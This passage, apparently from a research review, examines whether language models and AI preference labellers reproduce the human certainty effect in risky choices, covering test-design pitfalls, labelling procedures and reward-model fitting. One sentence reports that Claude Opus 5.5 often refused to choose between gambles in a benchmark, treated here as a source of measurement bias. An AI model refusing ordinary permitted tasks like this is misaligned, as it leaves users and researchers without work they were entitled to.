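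Repeated choices give better evidence. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich choose between 18 pairs of gambles, 11 times each, and timed every choice. People usually decide faster when their preference is clear, so the researchers counted a preference as established only if, for every time limit, the student had picked one option within that limit at least as often as the other. Under a broad class of models of random error, this result can't occur unless the student really prefers that option.

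Among students with established preferences, 9% to 14% preferred the gamble to the sure sum in the three common-ratio problems, but 52% to 65% preferred the riskier option when neither was certain. The kinds of error the method covers can't explain these shifts of 37 to 54 percentage points. The common-consequence effect was weaker, with shifts of 15 and 18 points in two problems and none in the third. The method established preferences in 93% of choices with a sure option and 86% of the others, which suggests that people make fewer errors when one option is certain. If so, common-consequence problems are not fully protected from error either.

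The original critics have since found the effect too, but only for some gambles. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, asked 2,102 participants for valuations across 20 combinations of probabilities. Both Allais effects appeared near the classic problems. The common-ratio effect weakened as the factor dividing the probabilities shrank, and it disappeared at the smallest factors tested. The common-consequence effect reversed strongly when the larger prize was less likely.

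The common-ratio effect is therefore real near the classic problems, but the 1979 shift of 0.45 does not hold across designs. Averaged over the 143 designs, 67% of people chose the safer option when it was certain and 48% when both options were risky, a shift of 0.19. GPT-4's certainty score of 0.20 is less than half the 1979 shift but almost equal to this average. Similarly, a model with a negative shift on a common-consequence problem may be choosing as people do when given the same probabilities. Showing that a model amplifies, weakens or reverses the human pattern requires human answers to the same items.

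### Memorised problems

If a model remembers the 1979 problems from its training, recalling the majority answers would make it look as if it had inherited the human anomalies, and recalling the explanation that those answers are inconsistent would make it look as if the anomalies had been removed. This can be tested by changing the published amounts while keeping the structure of the problems. Multiplying $3,000 and $4,000 by 0.9, for example, gives $2,700 and $3,600, and a chooser whose utility is a power of the amount treats both versions alike. A large difference between a model's answers to the two versions would suggest that it remembers the published problems.

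This fault mainly weakens Nobandegani and colleagues' support for removal. The new pairs that Ge and colleagues wrote are less exposed to it, although a model could still recognise the 33% and 34% chances from the common-consequence problem in one of them.

### The order of the options

A model that always picks the first option has no attitude to risk. If the safer option comes first when it is certain and second when both options are risky, the model's shift is 1, which looks like extreme amplification of the human anomaly. If the researcher uses both orders equally often, its shift is 0, which looks like complete removal of the anomaly.

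Using both orders removes the tilt but can still shrink the measured shift. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing the safer option are 2 when that option is certain and −2 when both options are risky, which is a violation with a shift of 0.76. Now suppose that coming first adds 3 to an option's log-odds and coming second subtracts 3. Averaged over both orders, the safer option's share is 63% in one problem and 37% in the other. The shift is then only 0.26, so a strong human pattern would look as if it had been partly removed. The majority choice still flips, so the stricter test still detects the violation. Averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages recovers the original 2 and −2.

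Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were highly sensitive to the order of the options, while reasoning models were almost unaffected. A near-zero shift in a conversational model is therefore weak evidence that the anomaly has been removed, unless the researchers report each order separately.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, presented gambles in both orders and used a majority-based test to check whether a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C also usually prefers A to C. They collected 60,000 choices from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using six ways of writing the odds and prizes and ten random seeds. Clear violations were rare and occurred only in versions tuned for chat or instructions, even though small changes in presentation could alter the answers considerably.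 The method would also work for matched Allais pairs, although they test a different axiom.

### Temperature

Part of a model's random error comes from the temperature, which the researcher chooses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that sampling a one-token answer is equivalent to adding an independent random error to each option's logit and picking the option with the highest total. The errors grow with the temperature. They distort a comparison of choice shares if the gap between the logits shrinks when the lotteries' probabilities are scaled down, as it would if logits were proportional to expected utility.

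The table compares two hypothetical models. Both have a logit gap of 2 in favour of the safer option when it is certain. When both options are risky, the consistent model's gap is 0.5 and the inconsistent model's gap is −0.5.

| Temperature | Shift of the consistent model | Shift of the inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
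| Close to 0 | 0 | 1 |

A shift caused by sampling error disappears at low temperatures, while one caused by a change of preference grows, so running the same items at temperatures of 1 and 0.2 would distinguish them. A temperature of 0.5 would not be low enough, because the consistent model's shift has hardly changed by then. A positive shift that disappears would no longer be evidence for inheritance, nor would a negative one still be evidence for a reversed pattern. The last row shows the risk of amplification at temperatures near zero, where even a slight inconsistency produces the largest possible shift.

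Studies use widely different temperatures. Nobandegani and colleagues used 0 and Ge and colleagues used 1, which could explain part of any difference between their results. The calculation in the table fits reasoning models less well, because they sample every step of their reasoning and may be almost certain of the answer by the time they state it.

### Refused and unreadable answers

Some answers contain no usable choice. Ge and colleagues marked these as invalid and calculated choice rates from the rest. This may bias the rates if a model tends to avoid recommending gambles, because the missing answers would then differ from the valid ones. Suppose a model would choose each option in half of its runs in both problems, but when a sure sum is available, it refuses to answer in half of the runs where it would have chosen the gamble. Out of 100 runs, 50 favour the sure sum, 25 favour the gamble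 and 25 are missing. The reported share is 67% for the sure sum in this problem and 50% for the corresponding option in the other, a shift of 17 percentage points caused entirely by dropping the refusals.

Refusals of this kind would make a model look more human than it is, so they mainly weaken the inheritance view. Researchers can detect these refusals by reporting how many answers are missing from each problem. They can also recalculate the shift twice, counting every missing answer first as the gamble and then as the sure sum, which gives a range from 0 to 0.25 in the example. Refusals remain a concern with current models, since Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*.

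Forcing a short answer avoids refusals but changes the task. Song and colleagues restricted every model to a single token because some base models produced unusable text. They note that this may prevent a model from reasoning. If calculation removes the human pattern, finding the pattern in a test that prevents calculation doesn't show that it persists in models that normally work through the problem.

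### Token probabilities and sampled answers

Researchers can avoid sampling error by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B" before it writes anything. This gives the strength of the preference from one run, and a change in the sign of the logit gap between the two problems shows that the preferred option has changed.

But the two tokens may hold little of the total probability. If "A" has 6%, "B" has 2% and the rest is on words that would begin a sentence, the model appears to favour A by three to one, but that ratio is based on only 8% of the probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports the combined probability of the permitted answers as a separate index, so readers can see when this happens. The paper also compares one-token choices to fast, intuitive judgment in people. A model's first-token probabilities may favour the sure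 sum even if the model would choose the gamble after writing out a calculation.

This fault matters most when a study measures tuned models with one method and base models with the other, as Itzhak and colleagues did. Part of the apparent effect of tuning could then come from the difference in method. This weakens the claim that tuning creates the human pattern, but not the finding that some tuned models have it. Applying both methods to the same items would show whether the method affects the results, for any model whose probabilities are available.

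### The smallest design that could separate the outcomes

The design needs matched pairs, since a shift can't be calculated without both halves. McGranaghan and colleagues' 2026 experiment has an economical way to build them, in which three choices supply a common-ratio pair and a common-consequence pair:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum against a simple gamble | $27 for sure | $35 at 90% |
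| Sure sum against a mixed gamble | $27 for sure | $35 at 9%, $27 at 90%, nothing at 1% |
| Both options risky | $27 at 10% | $35 at 9% |

Both pairs involve a choice between two risky options. A new test would keep this structure but change the prizes and probabilities, so that a model can't recall the items.

The amounts need to be chosen carefully. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities for a chooser with moderate probability weighting, and only 383 produced the common-ratio switch. In all 383, the sure sum was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's expected value. Within that range, some sets should favour the safer option and others the gamble, so that random error raises the shift in some sets, lowers it in others, and roughly cancels in the average. McGranaghan and colleagues used pilot data to balance their paired choices in this way.

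Twelve sets of three choices, in both orders, with 20 samples of each, come to 1,440 answers per model. Sampling error in the average shift would be about 0.03, although differences between sets would add to the uncertainty. Rerunning a few sets at a low temperature would check whether error produced the shifts. With around 360 human participants, the number Ge and colleagues recruited, the standard error of each human shift would be at most about 0.04. Participants should see the same wording as the models. They should also choose without real payment, as the models do, because Blavatskyy and colleagues found the effect more often with large hypothetical prizes. Some should answer twice, to measure human error as well.

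| Outcome | Model's shift compared with people's | Check against artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits | Similar, and larger on the sets where people's is larger | The majority flips on the same sets |
| Amplifies | Larger in the same direction | The difference remains at a temperature of 1 |
| Removes | Near zero where people have a clear shift | Choices are far from 50% and agree in both orders |
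| Reverses | Opposite in sign | The majority flips the other way and the shift survives at a low temperature |

A few sets should use probabilities at which people reverse the common-consequence effect. A model that has learnt the human pattern should reverse it there too, while one that has only learnt to favour sure sums will not.

Ge and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design, and what it mainly lacks is the matched pairs.

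## How instructions and labelling procedure change the pattern

To get a preference label from a model, a developer has to word a question, decide how the model should answer and turn the answer into a record. Each step can strengthen, weaken or remove a certainty effect. Most of the evidence on instructions comes from choices between money gambles. The evidence on procedure comes from real preference labels for summaries and chatbot replies, which the researchers did not check for a certainty effect.

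### Choosing, predicting and judging

The same result means something different depending on whether a developer asks a labeller to choose for itself, predict what people would choose, or judge which answer is better.

| Task | Example question | Meaning of a 0.45 shift on the 1979 common-ratio problem |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Which option would you take? | The model shares the human inconsistency |
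| Predicting | What share of people would take each option? | The model describes people accurately |
| Judging | Which answer gives the user better advice? | The model's idea of good advice depends on whether an outcome is certain |

A model with no certainty effect of its own should still show one when it predicts people's choices, if it predicts them well.

Labelling in practice mixes these tasks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared training on AI labels with training on human ones. It asked the labeller which of two texts was better, which is a request for a judgment, but evaluated the labeller by how often its choice matched a human annotator's. A developer who picks the prompt with the highest agreement is selecting for accurate prediction of human preferences. If the human labels contain a certainty effect, this selection would tend to favour a labeller that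 reproduces it.

Models may also mix up choosing with predicting what the user would choose. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans? (2026)* finds that context shifts models' choices in predictable ways, and that the frontier models in its sample were the most sensitive to it. One explanation it offers is that models infer the user's beliefs and preferences from the context and decide accordingly. If so, a model's answer to "which would you take?" is partly a prediction of what the user would take.

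### Predicting what people choose

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict people's choices between gambles. Its 9,831 problems came from choices13k, a public collection in which at least 15 people answered each problem. The researchers asked models to predict one participant's choice, to predict the share of participants choosing each gamble, or to choose a gamble themselves. The paper was first released in 2024, and the models it tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now several generations old.

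When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions of people's individual choices had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher expected value. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the same rule. GPT-4o's own choices had a correlation of 0.90, so asking it to predict a person's choice made little difference and did not by itself bring back the human pattern. In the 1979 problems, the riskier option always has the higher expected value, so a labeller that predicted this way would have a shift near zero.

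Without reasoning, the models matched neither people nor the expected-value rule well. Liu and colleagues' best interpretation of GPT-4 Turbo's answers was that some fit the assumption that people use the probabilities correctly, and others did not depend on the probabilities at all.

Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised their mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. Both Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. Correlation is higher when predictions rise and fall with the share of people who take a gamble, while squared error also increases when predictions are too extreme. If 65% of people take a gamble, a prediction of 100% correctly identifies the majority choice but is 35 percentage points too high.

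When the researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices. The model could evidently predict less rational choices, but it did not do so when asked about people.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In an earlier experiment, people saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet. They reasoned as if the chooser were almost perfectly rational. The models did the same task in a second experiment. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of the 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, and the correlation was 0.87 in a version with electric shocks instead of sweets.

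Liu and colleagues distinguish alignment with how people behave from alignment with how people expect others to behave. They cite earlier research in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves. Human annotators asked to predict other people's choices might understate the certainty effect too. A labeller with no shift could then agree with the annotators but be wrong about actual choices. Nobody collected human predictions for the gambles in this study, so the size of the annotators' error is unknown.

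### Imitating particular people

Describing a person to the model can make its choices too cautious instead of too rational. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used lottery surveys of 1,307 people in four cities. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, each person's age, sex, education, income and city, and had the model answer as that person. They then fitted a coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, to the real and simulated choices. A value of 0 means indifference to risk, and higher values mean more caution. The table shows the averages for prompts in English.

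| City | Safer option | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Certain | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | Certain | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | Usually risky | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | Usually risky | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

These differences are large. One Sydney lottery offered an equal chance of 20 or 0.5, with an expected value of 10.25. A person with the average human coefficient would value it at about 7.3. The coefficient for GPT-4o's imitations implies a value of 1.7, and the coefficient for o1-mini's implies 5.6.

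GPT-4o overstated caution most in Sydney and Hong Kong, where the safer option was a sure sum. An exaggerated certainty effect would produce this result, but the cities also differed in prizes, probabilities and respondents, and o1-mini's errors did not follow this pattern. The researchers fitted only a utility curve, which cannot represent a certainty effect, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

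The language of the prompt also mattered. Switching to Chinese raised GPT-4o's coefficient for Nanjing from 0.36 to 0.95, further from that of the real respondents, even though most of the original answers in Nanjing and Hong Kong had been collected in Chinese. GPT-4o was too rational in one study and too cautious in the other, and both results may depend on whether it could write out its calculations. Song and colleagues told the models to compare expected values but to give only their final choice.

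A persona can also change a model's stated attitude to risk without changing how it values gambles. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small open models 400 invented personas. Llama 3 8B classified 44% of the male personas and 4% of the female ones as risk-loving. When it compared gambles with sure sums as each persona, the average exponent of its fitted value function was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women.

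The researchers then turned the classifications into training data. If a model had classified a persona as risk-loving, they used a statement such as "Risk adds excitement and adventure to life" as the preferred answer and a more cautious statement as the rejected one. Because the model's classifications determined the preference labels, any stereotypes in them would have entered the training data. The researchers report that this training improved the match between personas and risk preferences. But they trained for a general liking or dislike of risk, which a model can learn without learning a certainty effect.

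### Fear prompts that overshoot

Instructions to feel an emotion can shift a model's choices much further than emotions shift people's. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however much the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. Prompting it to feel anger made it gamble more, even when the gamble had the lower expected value. Studies of people find shifts in the same directions, but the model's were often extreme, and milder wording did not reliably reduce them.

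The researchers also induced fear by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. This made the model more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the expected value rose. The difference from prompted fear may come from how the model uses the prompt. In the researchers' illustration, the model calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. A model that reasons before giving its verdict may therefore still not follow its own calculation.

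A frightened persona that always takes the safer option is extremely cautious but shows no certainty effect, because its choices do not shift when that option becomes certain. The gambling test always offered a sure sum, so it cannot distinguish extreme caution from an extreme certainty effect.

The weighting curve fitted under the fear prompt does not settle the matter either. It was strongly convex, so even a high probability received a low weight. A simple curve of this kind, w(p) = p³, gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.51. Someone with this curve who values money in proportion to its amount would take the safer option in all four of the 1979 choices, and so would show no shift on either problem.

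### Training on human choices

Fine-tuning brings models much closer to human choices than the prompts described above do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from human experiments. Its training counts only errors in predicting what people did, not errors in predicting the description of the experiment. Zhu, Xie and colleagues report in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) that Centaur predicts human behaviour better than specialised cognitive models.

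Researchers compared Centaur's training method with ordinary fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the choices13k problems. In the reinforcement learning version, the model wrote some reasoning and then predicted the share of people who would choose each option. Its main reward was 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual shares.

All three methods worked about equally well, with mean squared errors between 0.014 and 0.016 on problems the model had not seen, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions with reasoning had a typical error of about 40 points, although the two studies tested different sets of problems.

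After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning most often mentioned expected value and risk aversion, and less often the certainty effect. Zhu and colleagues then replaced the human choice shares with those of an imaginary chooser who always maximises expected value. The model's reasoning shifted to calculating and comparing expected values. The same method can therefore train a model towards the human pattern or away from it, depending on the data.

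A low average error does not prove that a model has learnt the certainty effect. Across the 143 common-ratio designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed, the average human shift was 19 percentage points. If a model underpredicted safe choices by 12 points when one option was a sure sum, and overpredicted them by 12 points when neither was, its predicted shift would be slightly negative. Only comparing matched pairs would reveal this. The model's stated reasoning is not proof either, since a model can name the certainty effect without applying it correctly.

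Pretraining data can also affect agreement with people. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice (2024)* describes a language model pretrained on synthetic expected-value calculations. The model's internal representations predicted human choices better than many established behavioural models when the probabilities and amounts in those calculations occurred about as often as they do in real life. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* points out that agreement between human and model choices is not enough to show that the same mechanism produced both.

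### From a prompt to a soft label

Lee and colleagues describe their labelling procedure in enough detail to work out how each step might change a certainty effect. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, since replaced by newer ones, to compare chatbot replies and summaries of Reddit posts. They measured agreement with human annotators rather than the certainty effect, so the changes suggested below are inferences from experiments on gambles.

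**Instructions.** The task description that opens the prompt has a short version, which essentially asks which answer is better, and a longer version, which resembles the guidance that human annotators receive. The longer one raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4% but changed it by less than one point for replies.

Criteria such as accuracy and coverage do not specify how a labeller should compare a sure outcome with a risky one, so it would probably use its own attitude to risk. A more specific instruction could change that. Bini and colleagues report in a 2026 version of their work that prompting models to make rational decisions reduces their biases. Telling a labeller to compare expected values should therefore move its shift closer to zero, but it would also discourage ordinary caution.

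The developer can then show the labeller example pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. With the short instructions, two examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% but slightly lowered it on summaries and helpfulness. Even an example unrelated to risk could weaken a certainty effect, as one did for DaVinci-003 in Itzhak and colleagues' tests. An example whose preferred answer recommends a guaranteed outcome might strengthen it.

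**Reasoning before the verdict.** The labeller first explains which answer is better, then a second prompt adds this explanation to the original material and asks for the verdict. With the short instructions, this raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on all three tasks. Explaining first should weaken a certainty effect if the explanation compares the possible outcomes and their probabilities. An explanation that covers only coherence and accuracy, two of the qualities the summary prompt mentions, would probably not change the effect.

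The developer reads the probabilities that the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, instead of asking it to write out its verdict. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other.

Reasoning can hide how strong a model's preference is. Once the model has concluded in its explanation that answer 1 is better, it may give "1" a probability close to 100%, even if another explanation would have favoured answer 2. A soft label with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has almost the same effect as a hard one. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with gambles. On 1,000 randomly chosen problems, the models' answers after reasoning were completely deterministic at a temperature of 0.7.

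Lee and colleagues tried sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting probabilities, which should restore some of the lost uncertainty, but agreement with annotators fell. However, their agreement measure reduces each soft label to a single winner before comparing it with the human verdict, so it cannot show whether a label of 0.6 is closer than a label of 0.99 to the share of people who would prefer that answer.

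The developer shows the labeller each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two sets of probabilities. This step was needed because the largest PaLM 2 model favoured the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. In those pairs, the largest model usually favoured the answer shown first, while the smallest almost always favoured the one shown second.

Averaging across the two orders produces labels near 50% for such pairs. If a labeller gives whichever answer appears first a probability of 95% in one order and 90% in the other, the averaged label is 52.5% for one answer and 47.5% for the other. As in tests on gambles, averaging can hide part of a certainty effect. If the developer then keeps only the preferred answer, a difference of five percentage points decides the label.

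Lee and colleagues also tested a method in which the labeller rates each answer separately from 1 to 10. The developer averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one, and uses the rescaled average directly as the reward in training. Because the labeller never sees a sure option next to a risky one, a preference that depends on comparing them may not appear. The preference-reversal experiment suggests that separate scores could also favour different advice from pairwise labels.

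The researchers warn that AI feedback may transfer a labeller's biases to the preferences it generates, and that training may then amplify them. They did not test whether this happens with attitudes to risk.

### How hard labels amplify a shift

A labeller that has learnt the 1979 common-ratio shares of 80% and 35% exactly will reproduce the human shift of 0.45 if it reports those shares as soft labels. With the same knowledge, a labeller that always reports the majority choice turns the shares into 100% and 0%, which raises the shift to 1.00.

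This effect does not arise with human annotators when a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair. Each label is hard, but across many similar pairs the shares of labels favouring the safer option are still 80% and 35%, so the shift remains 0.45. An AI labeller could produce the same result by sampling each verdict from its probabilities. Taking the majority verdict of three people, a common way to reduce noise, changes the shares to 90% and 28% and raises the shift to 0.61.

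| Shares choosing the safer option | Shift with soft labels or one random person per pair | Shift with the majority of three people | Shift when the labeller always reports the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 35% (1979) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 67% and 48% (average of 143 designs) | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 90% and 60% (hypothetical) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 |

In the second row, a modest difference produces the largest possible shift because the two shares are on opposite sides of 50%. In the third, a larger difference disappears because both shares are above 50%. Hard labels can thus amplify a certainty effect or remove it. Over a varied set of problems, some shifts would grow and others would vanish, so the average shift could increase or decrease.

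The wording of a prediction task can have the same effect. If a developer asks what one unknown person would choose, the best guess is always the majority choice. The developer can avoid this by asking for the share of people who would choose each option and keeping the answer as a soft label.

A training reward can also encourage false certainty. Zhu and colleagues used the share of people choosing an option as the target. If they had used one randomly chosen person's answer instead, with the same reward formula, the model would have learned to exaggerate the majority. When people split 80 to 20, predicting 80% would earn an average reward of 0.68, while predicting 100% would earn 0.80. A squared-error penalty would avoid this, because its average is lowest when the model predicts the true share.

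### From gambles to written answers

None of the researchers cited in this section had a labeller judge matched pairs of written advice, with a sure outcome in one pair and only risky outcomes in the other. Any claim about whether the gamble results carry over to labels is therefore an inference.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of instructions may carry over poorly from one kind of task to another. The personas that changed Llama 3 8B's descriptions of people's attitudes to risk had no visible effect on its fitted value function. Tak and colleagues found that emotional prompts had more stable effects on structured choices than on judgments about short written cases. A test on gambles could therefore miss an attitude that appears in written answers, or find one that is absent from them.

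Other differences between answers can also hide a certainty effect. The 1979 shares of 80% and 35% correspond to log-odds of 1.39 and −0.62 in favour of the safer option. Suppose a labeller with these preferences compares two pieces of advice, and the one recommending the safer option is also much better written, which adds 3 to its log-odds in both cases. The labeller then chooses that advice with a probability of 99% when the safer option is certain and 92% when both options are risky. The shift falls from 0.45 to 0.07 with soft labels and to zero with hard ones. If influences on a verdict add up in this way, a certainty effect matters most when two answers are otherwise about equally good.

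High overall agreement with annotators is not evidence that the effect is absent. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on summaries only for pairs where the human annotator had a clear preference, so their best result of 78% excludes the close cases. Advice about sure and risky outcomes may also be rare in the data. If it made up 1% of the pairs, getting all of them wrong would lower overall agreement by at most one percentage point.

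When a labeller compares plans, its preference may depend on whether it judges the whole plan or only a later step. Suppose two plans start with the same grant application, which has a 25% chance of success. If the application succeeds, the first plan leads to a certain $3,000 and the second to an 80% chance of $4,000. Judged from the start, the first plan offers a 25% chance of $3,000 and the second a 20% chance of $4,000. A labeller with the human common-ratio pattern would favour the second plan if it judged the complete plans, and the first if it judged only the step after the grant. A labeller that followed expected utility would prefer the same plan in both cases.

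A labeller might focus on the later step even when it sees the whole plan. In Bini and colleagues' earlier experiments, three of the four large models usually judged each of the linked gambles on its own. So the certainty effect in a labeller's judgements of plans may depend on whether the developer asks it to judge single steps or the whole plan, and on whether it combines the probabilities of the steps.

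### Hedged wording and uncertain outcomes

A labeller might prefer advice with a sure outcome because it sounds more confident. "You will receive $30,000 if you settle" needs no qualification, while honest advice to pursue the lawsuit has to say that the user may lose. If a labeller marks down words such as "may" and "probably", the recommendation to settle gains an advantage regardless of how the labeller values a guaranteed payment.

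A penalty for hedging can look like a certainty effect even in matched pairs. Suppose two answers are otherwise equally good, and hedging lowers an answer's log-odds by 1. When only the riskier recommendation contains a hedge, the labeller picks the safer one 73% of the time. When both outcomes are risky, both answers contain a hedge, so the penalties cancel and the labeller picks each answer half the time. The result is a shift of 0.23, even though the labeller has no preference for sure outcomes.

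A penalty for hedging is therefore not by itself evidence of a certainty effect. The same penalty would apply to hedged answers about the date of a battle or the cause of a software fault, where the user is not choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble. A hedge expresses how confident the writer is in a statement, whereas a certainty effect is the extra weight a labeller gives to an outcome because it is sure. An answer can state a risk with complete confidence, as in "this option has exactly an 80% chance of paying $40,000".

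A test could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the outcomes by varying them independently. In one version, the answer recommending a sure $30,000 would be tentative ("settling may suit you better") and the answer recommending the lawsuit would be firm ("go to court, where you have an 80% chance of $40,000"). Another version would reverse the tones. Both versions would then be repeated with the same wording but with a 25% chance of $30,000 and a 20% chance of $40,000. If the labeller's preference shifts between the two sets of odds by the same amount whichever answer is tentative, hedging does not explain the shift. If the shift disappears when both answers in every pair are equally firm, the labeller was responding to the wording.

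## What a reward model learns from labels that break expected utility

An AI labeller with the human certainty effect produces training data that break the independence axiom. A reward model that scores each option as a whole can reproduce the effect exactly, but one that scores outcomes and takes their probability-weighted average cannot, because such an average always satisfies the axiom. The second kind of model has to fit the labels in another way, such as by giving a sum of money a higher score.

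No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model on AI labels of risky choices and measured the shift before and after. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reward model as learning to predict the AI evaluator's judgments, and warns that models trained this way may inherit or amplify the evaluator's flaws. For the certainty effect, the support for that warning consists of algebra, one simulation with artificial labellers, and experiments on related questions.

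### Scoring each description as a whole

The most common reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the pair a single score (Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

Nothing in this design separates the money from the odds. "$3,000 for sure" and "a 25% chance of $3,000" are different texts, and the model can give them unrelated scores. If a share p of the labels favours the safer option, the Bradley-Terry model fits that share exactly when

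r(safer) − r(riskier) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reward model must assign reward differences of 1.39 and −0.62 to match the 1979 common-ratio shares of 80% and 35%. The two problems involve four separate descriptions, so the model can fit each difference independently. The fitted model predicts both shares and reproduces the full human shift of 0.45.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows when a single score per answer can fit a set of labels. For the scores to fit, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In the paper's example, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with a probability of 2/3. The log-odds are 0.69 each and add up to 2.08, so no set of scores can match all three labels.

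A reward model can fit the two common-ratio comparisons exactly because they share no gamble and so form no loop. Adding comparisons between the problems would create loops, but the model could still fit the labels exactly if the labeller gives each gamble one value, as prospect theory assumes, and errs according to the logistic rule. A single score per gamble can then represent all of the labeller's preferences, including the anomaly. An exact fit may be impossible if the value the labeller gives a gamble depends on the alternative beside it.

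Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model can only tell apart options that its internal representation distinguishes. Suppose a model represents the sums of money but not the probabilities. It gives both $3,000 options one score and both $4,000 options another, so it must predict the same share choosing $3,000 in both problems. Its best prediction is the average, 57.5%. Its shift is zero even though it has not become rational. A near-zero shift in a reward model is therefore a good sign only if the model also responds to changes in the probabilities.

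### Scoring outcomes and averaging them

The second kind of reward model gives a score to each outcome, such as "the user receives $3,000", and values an option by averaging the scores of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. (This is not what developers usually call an outcome reward model, which predicts whether an answer is correct.) This design suits robotics, where an action can lead to several results. Reinforcement learning also does the averaging itself whenever the reward depends on the actual outcome, because it maximises the average reward.

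Only differences between scores matter, so we can set r($0) = 0. In the common-ratio problem with a sure sum, the safer option's lead is

D = r(3,000) − 0.8 × r(4,000)

When both options are risky, the 3,000 option leads by 0.25 × r(3,000) − 0.2 × r(4,000), which is a quarter of D, its lead when the 3,000 is certain. The two leads must therefore have the same sign. Matching the labels would require a lead of 1.39 when the 3,000 is certain and −0.62 when both options are risky, so the model can only fit a compromise between them.

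With equal numbers of labels in both problems and a noise scale of 1, the most probable fit satisfies

[0.80 − P(D)] + ¼ × [0.35 − P(D/4)] = 0

where P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the predicted share. The solution is D = 1.08. The model predicts that 75% of labels favour the safer option when it is certain and 57% when both options are risky. The second prediction has the wrong majority, since only 35% of the labels favoured that option. The remaining shift of 0.18 is no violation of independence either. It comes from the logistic rule, which moves predictions towards 50% as the lead shrinks.

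The model favours the sure sum because each label from the problem with two risky options has only a quarter as much effect on D as a sure-sum label. It would favour the $4,000 gamble only if the labels from the problem with two risky options outnumbered the sure-sum labels by more than eight to one. A developer who collects many labels about sure sums and few about pairs of risky options would tilt the model further towards the sure sum.

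Suppose other labels have fixed r(4,000) at 10. The labels with two risky options would by themselves set r(3,000) at 5.5, and the sure-sum labels would set it at 9.4. The joint fit sets it at 9.1. The model therefore represents the certainty effect as a higher value for $3,000. This error also affects choices without a sure option. The model scores a 50% chance of $3,000 slightly above a 45% chance of $4,000, although the expected values are $1,500 and $1,800. If r(4,000) were below about 5.4, the fit would score $3,000 above $4,000.

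In the common-consequence problem, by contrast, the safer option's lead is the same in both choices, so the model must predict the same share for it in each. In the 1979 labels, preferences were strong and opposite: 82% took the safer option in the first choice and 17% in the second. A model trained on these labels learns to predict 49.5% for both, which is near-indifference.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists risk aversion among the human biases that could make it harder for a reward model to learn people's true preferences. Ordinary risk aversion, however, is consistent with expected utility. If a labeller's utility is proportional to the square root of the amount won, $3,000 is worth 8.7 on a scale where $4,000 is worth 10, and a reward model that averages over outcomes can represent these values exactly.

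### Labels on results instead of gambles

A developer could try to keep the certainty effect out of the labels by showing the labeller only results. A comparison between "the user received $3,000" and "the user received $4,000" involves no odds, so the certainty effect cannot influence the label.

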